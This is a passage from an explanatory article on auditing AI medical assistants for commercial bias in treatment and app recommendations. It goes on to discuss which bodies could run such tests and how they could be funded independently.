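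Because experts often disagree about treatment, the researchers compared each model's recommendations with its own ratings rather than with an answer key. They asked 29 of the models to rate full lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 to +3. The recommendations and ratings largely agreed, but models were more likely to recommend poorly rated treatments when the question asked about one type of treatment than when it was open. Of the treatments that came up regularly, 136 of 777 had a rating below zero when the question asked about one type, compared with 8 of 239 when it was open.

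The answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. Models told 95% of patients and relatives to consult a professional, compared with 66% of clinicians. When asked the open question, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only FDA-approved drug for binge-eating disorder, to 92% of clinicians and 18% of patients. This gap may be partly because the clinicians' versions of the question always named the diagnosis, while the patients' versions often did not.

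When asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two heavily funded products, for every case. For the person with ordinary stress, Headspace appeared in 84% of answers to the question about apps but 6.5% of answers to the open question. Models also used brand names more often with patients than with clinicians. Zoloft appeared, with or without its generic name, in 35% of answers to patients that named the drug, compared with 17% of answers to clinicians.

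Flathers and colleagues say they cannot tell whether marketing caused these patterns or whether the products are common in the models' training text. The ratings do not settle this, because models also rated the two apps highly, at +2.2 and +1.9. If familiarity raises both the recommendation and the rating, comparing them will not reveal its effect.

In the long run, the audit will be useful mainly as a baseline, because developers retire models quickly and companies are learning to optimise their material for AI systems. The team plans to release the cases, code and answers so others can repeat the audit and look for changes. To test a medical assistant for commercial bias, researchers would need to add paired versions of each case and more repeats, since three answers per model to each question are too few to judge a single model. They would also need to test finished products, since this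 audit queried the models only through developers' programming interfaces.

### Who could run the tests

No single organisation is well placed to run all four checks.

| Tester | Best suited to | Access needed | Interest of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Tracing alerts and comparing prescribing between clinics | The text of each rule, a log of changes and its own prescribing records | Income from billable care |
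| Regulator | Finding out who paid for a change | Legal power to demand contracts, emails and internal test results | Government policy and budgets |
| Independent laboratory | Paired tests and comparisons with stricter bodies | The finished product, with advertisements on and off | Depends on its funder |

Hospitals can write testing access and advance notice of updates into their purchase contracts. A laboratory without such a contract would have to test a free assistant from outside. It could compare answers with and without promotional text in the question, but only the company can switch off its advertising system. Regulators have the strongest powers but may use them only once they have reason to suspect a company, and a laboratory's unexplained result could supply that reason.

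The company should not see the test cases in advance. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend sealed cases and assessors who do not know which system produced an answer. They warn that a sealed set stops being independent once developers use its results to revise the system, so a laboratory would need to keep adding new cases. This is probably the main expense, since clinicians have to write and check them.

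Funding can limit who can check the results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the benchmark by Bergamaschi and colleagues, which tested only Google's Gemini models and used Gemini to write and grade the cases. The BMJ's licence also prevents the team from releasing the cases, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The paper discloses all of this, and nothing suggests that the results are wrong. Flathers and colleagues had no specific funding for their audit, but the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US patient organisation, supports the wider project, so readers may also want to know who funds that organisation.

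If vendors hire their own testers, a laboratory that reports bias may lose its customers. Insurers could pay for the tests, but they gain when a test discredits an expensive drug. Public grants avoid both problems, and US government grants helped to fund Omar's study. But grants usually end after a few years, and the testing would have to continue.

Testing is probably best paid for through a shared fund. Hospitals could contribute through their group purchasing, or a public body could charge every vendor a fee in proportion to its number of users. Either way, the fund would choose the laboratory, pay it the same amount whatever it found, and require it to publish every result. Vendors would still supply some of the money, but no vendor could pick its tester or stop paying after a bad report. Group purchasing would not easily cover free assistants, because hospitals do not buy them, so including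 them would probably require a law imposing a fee.
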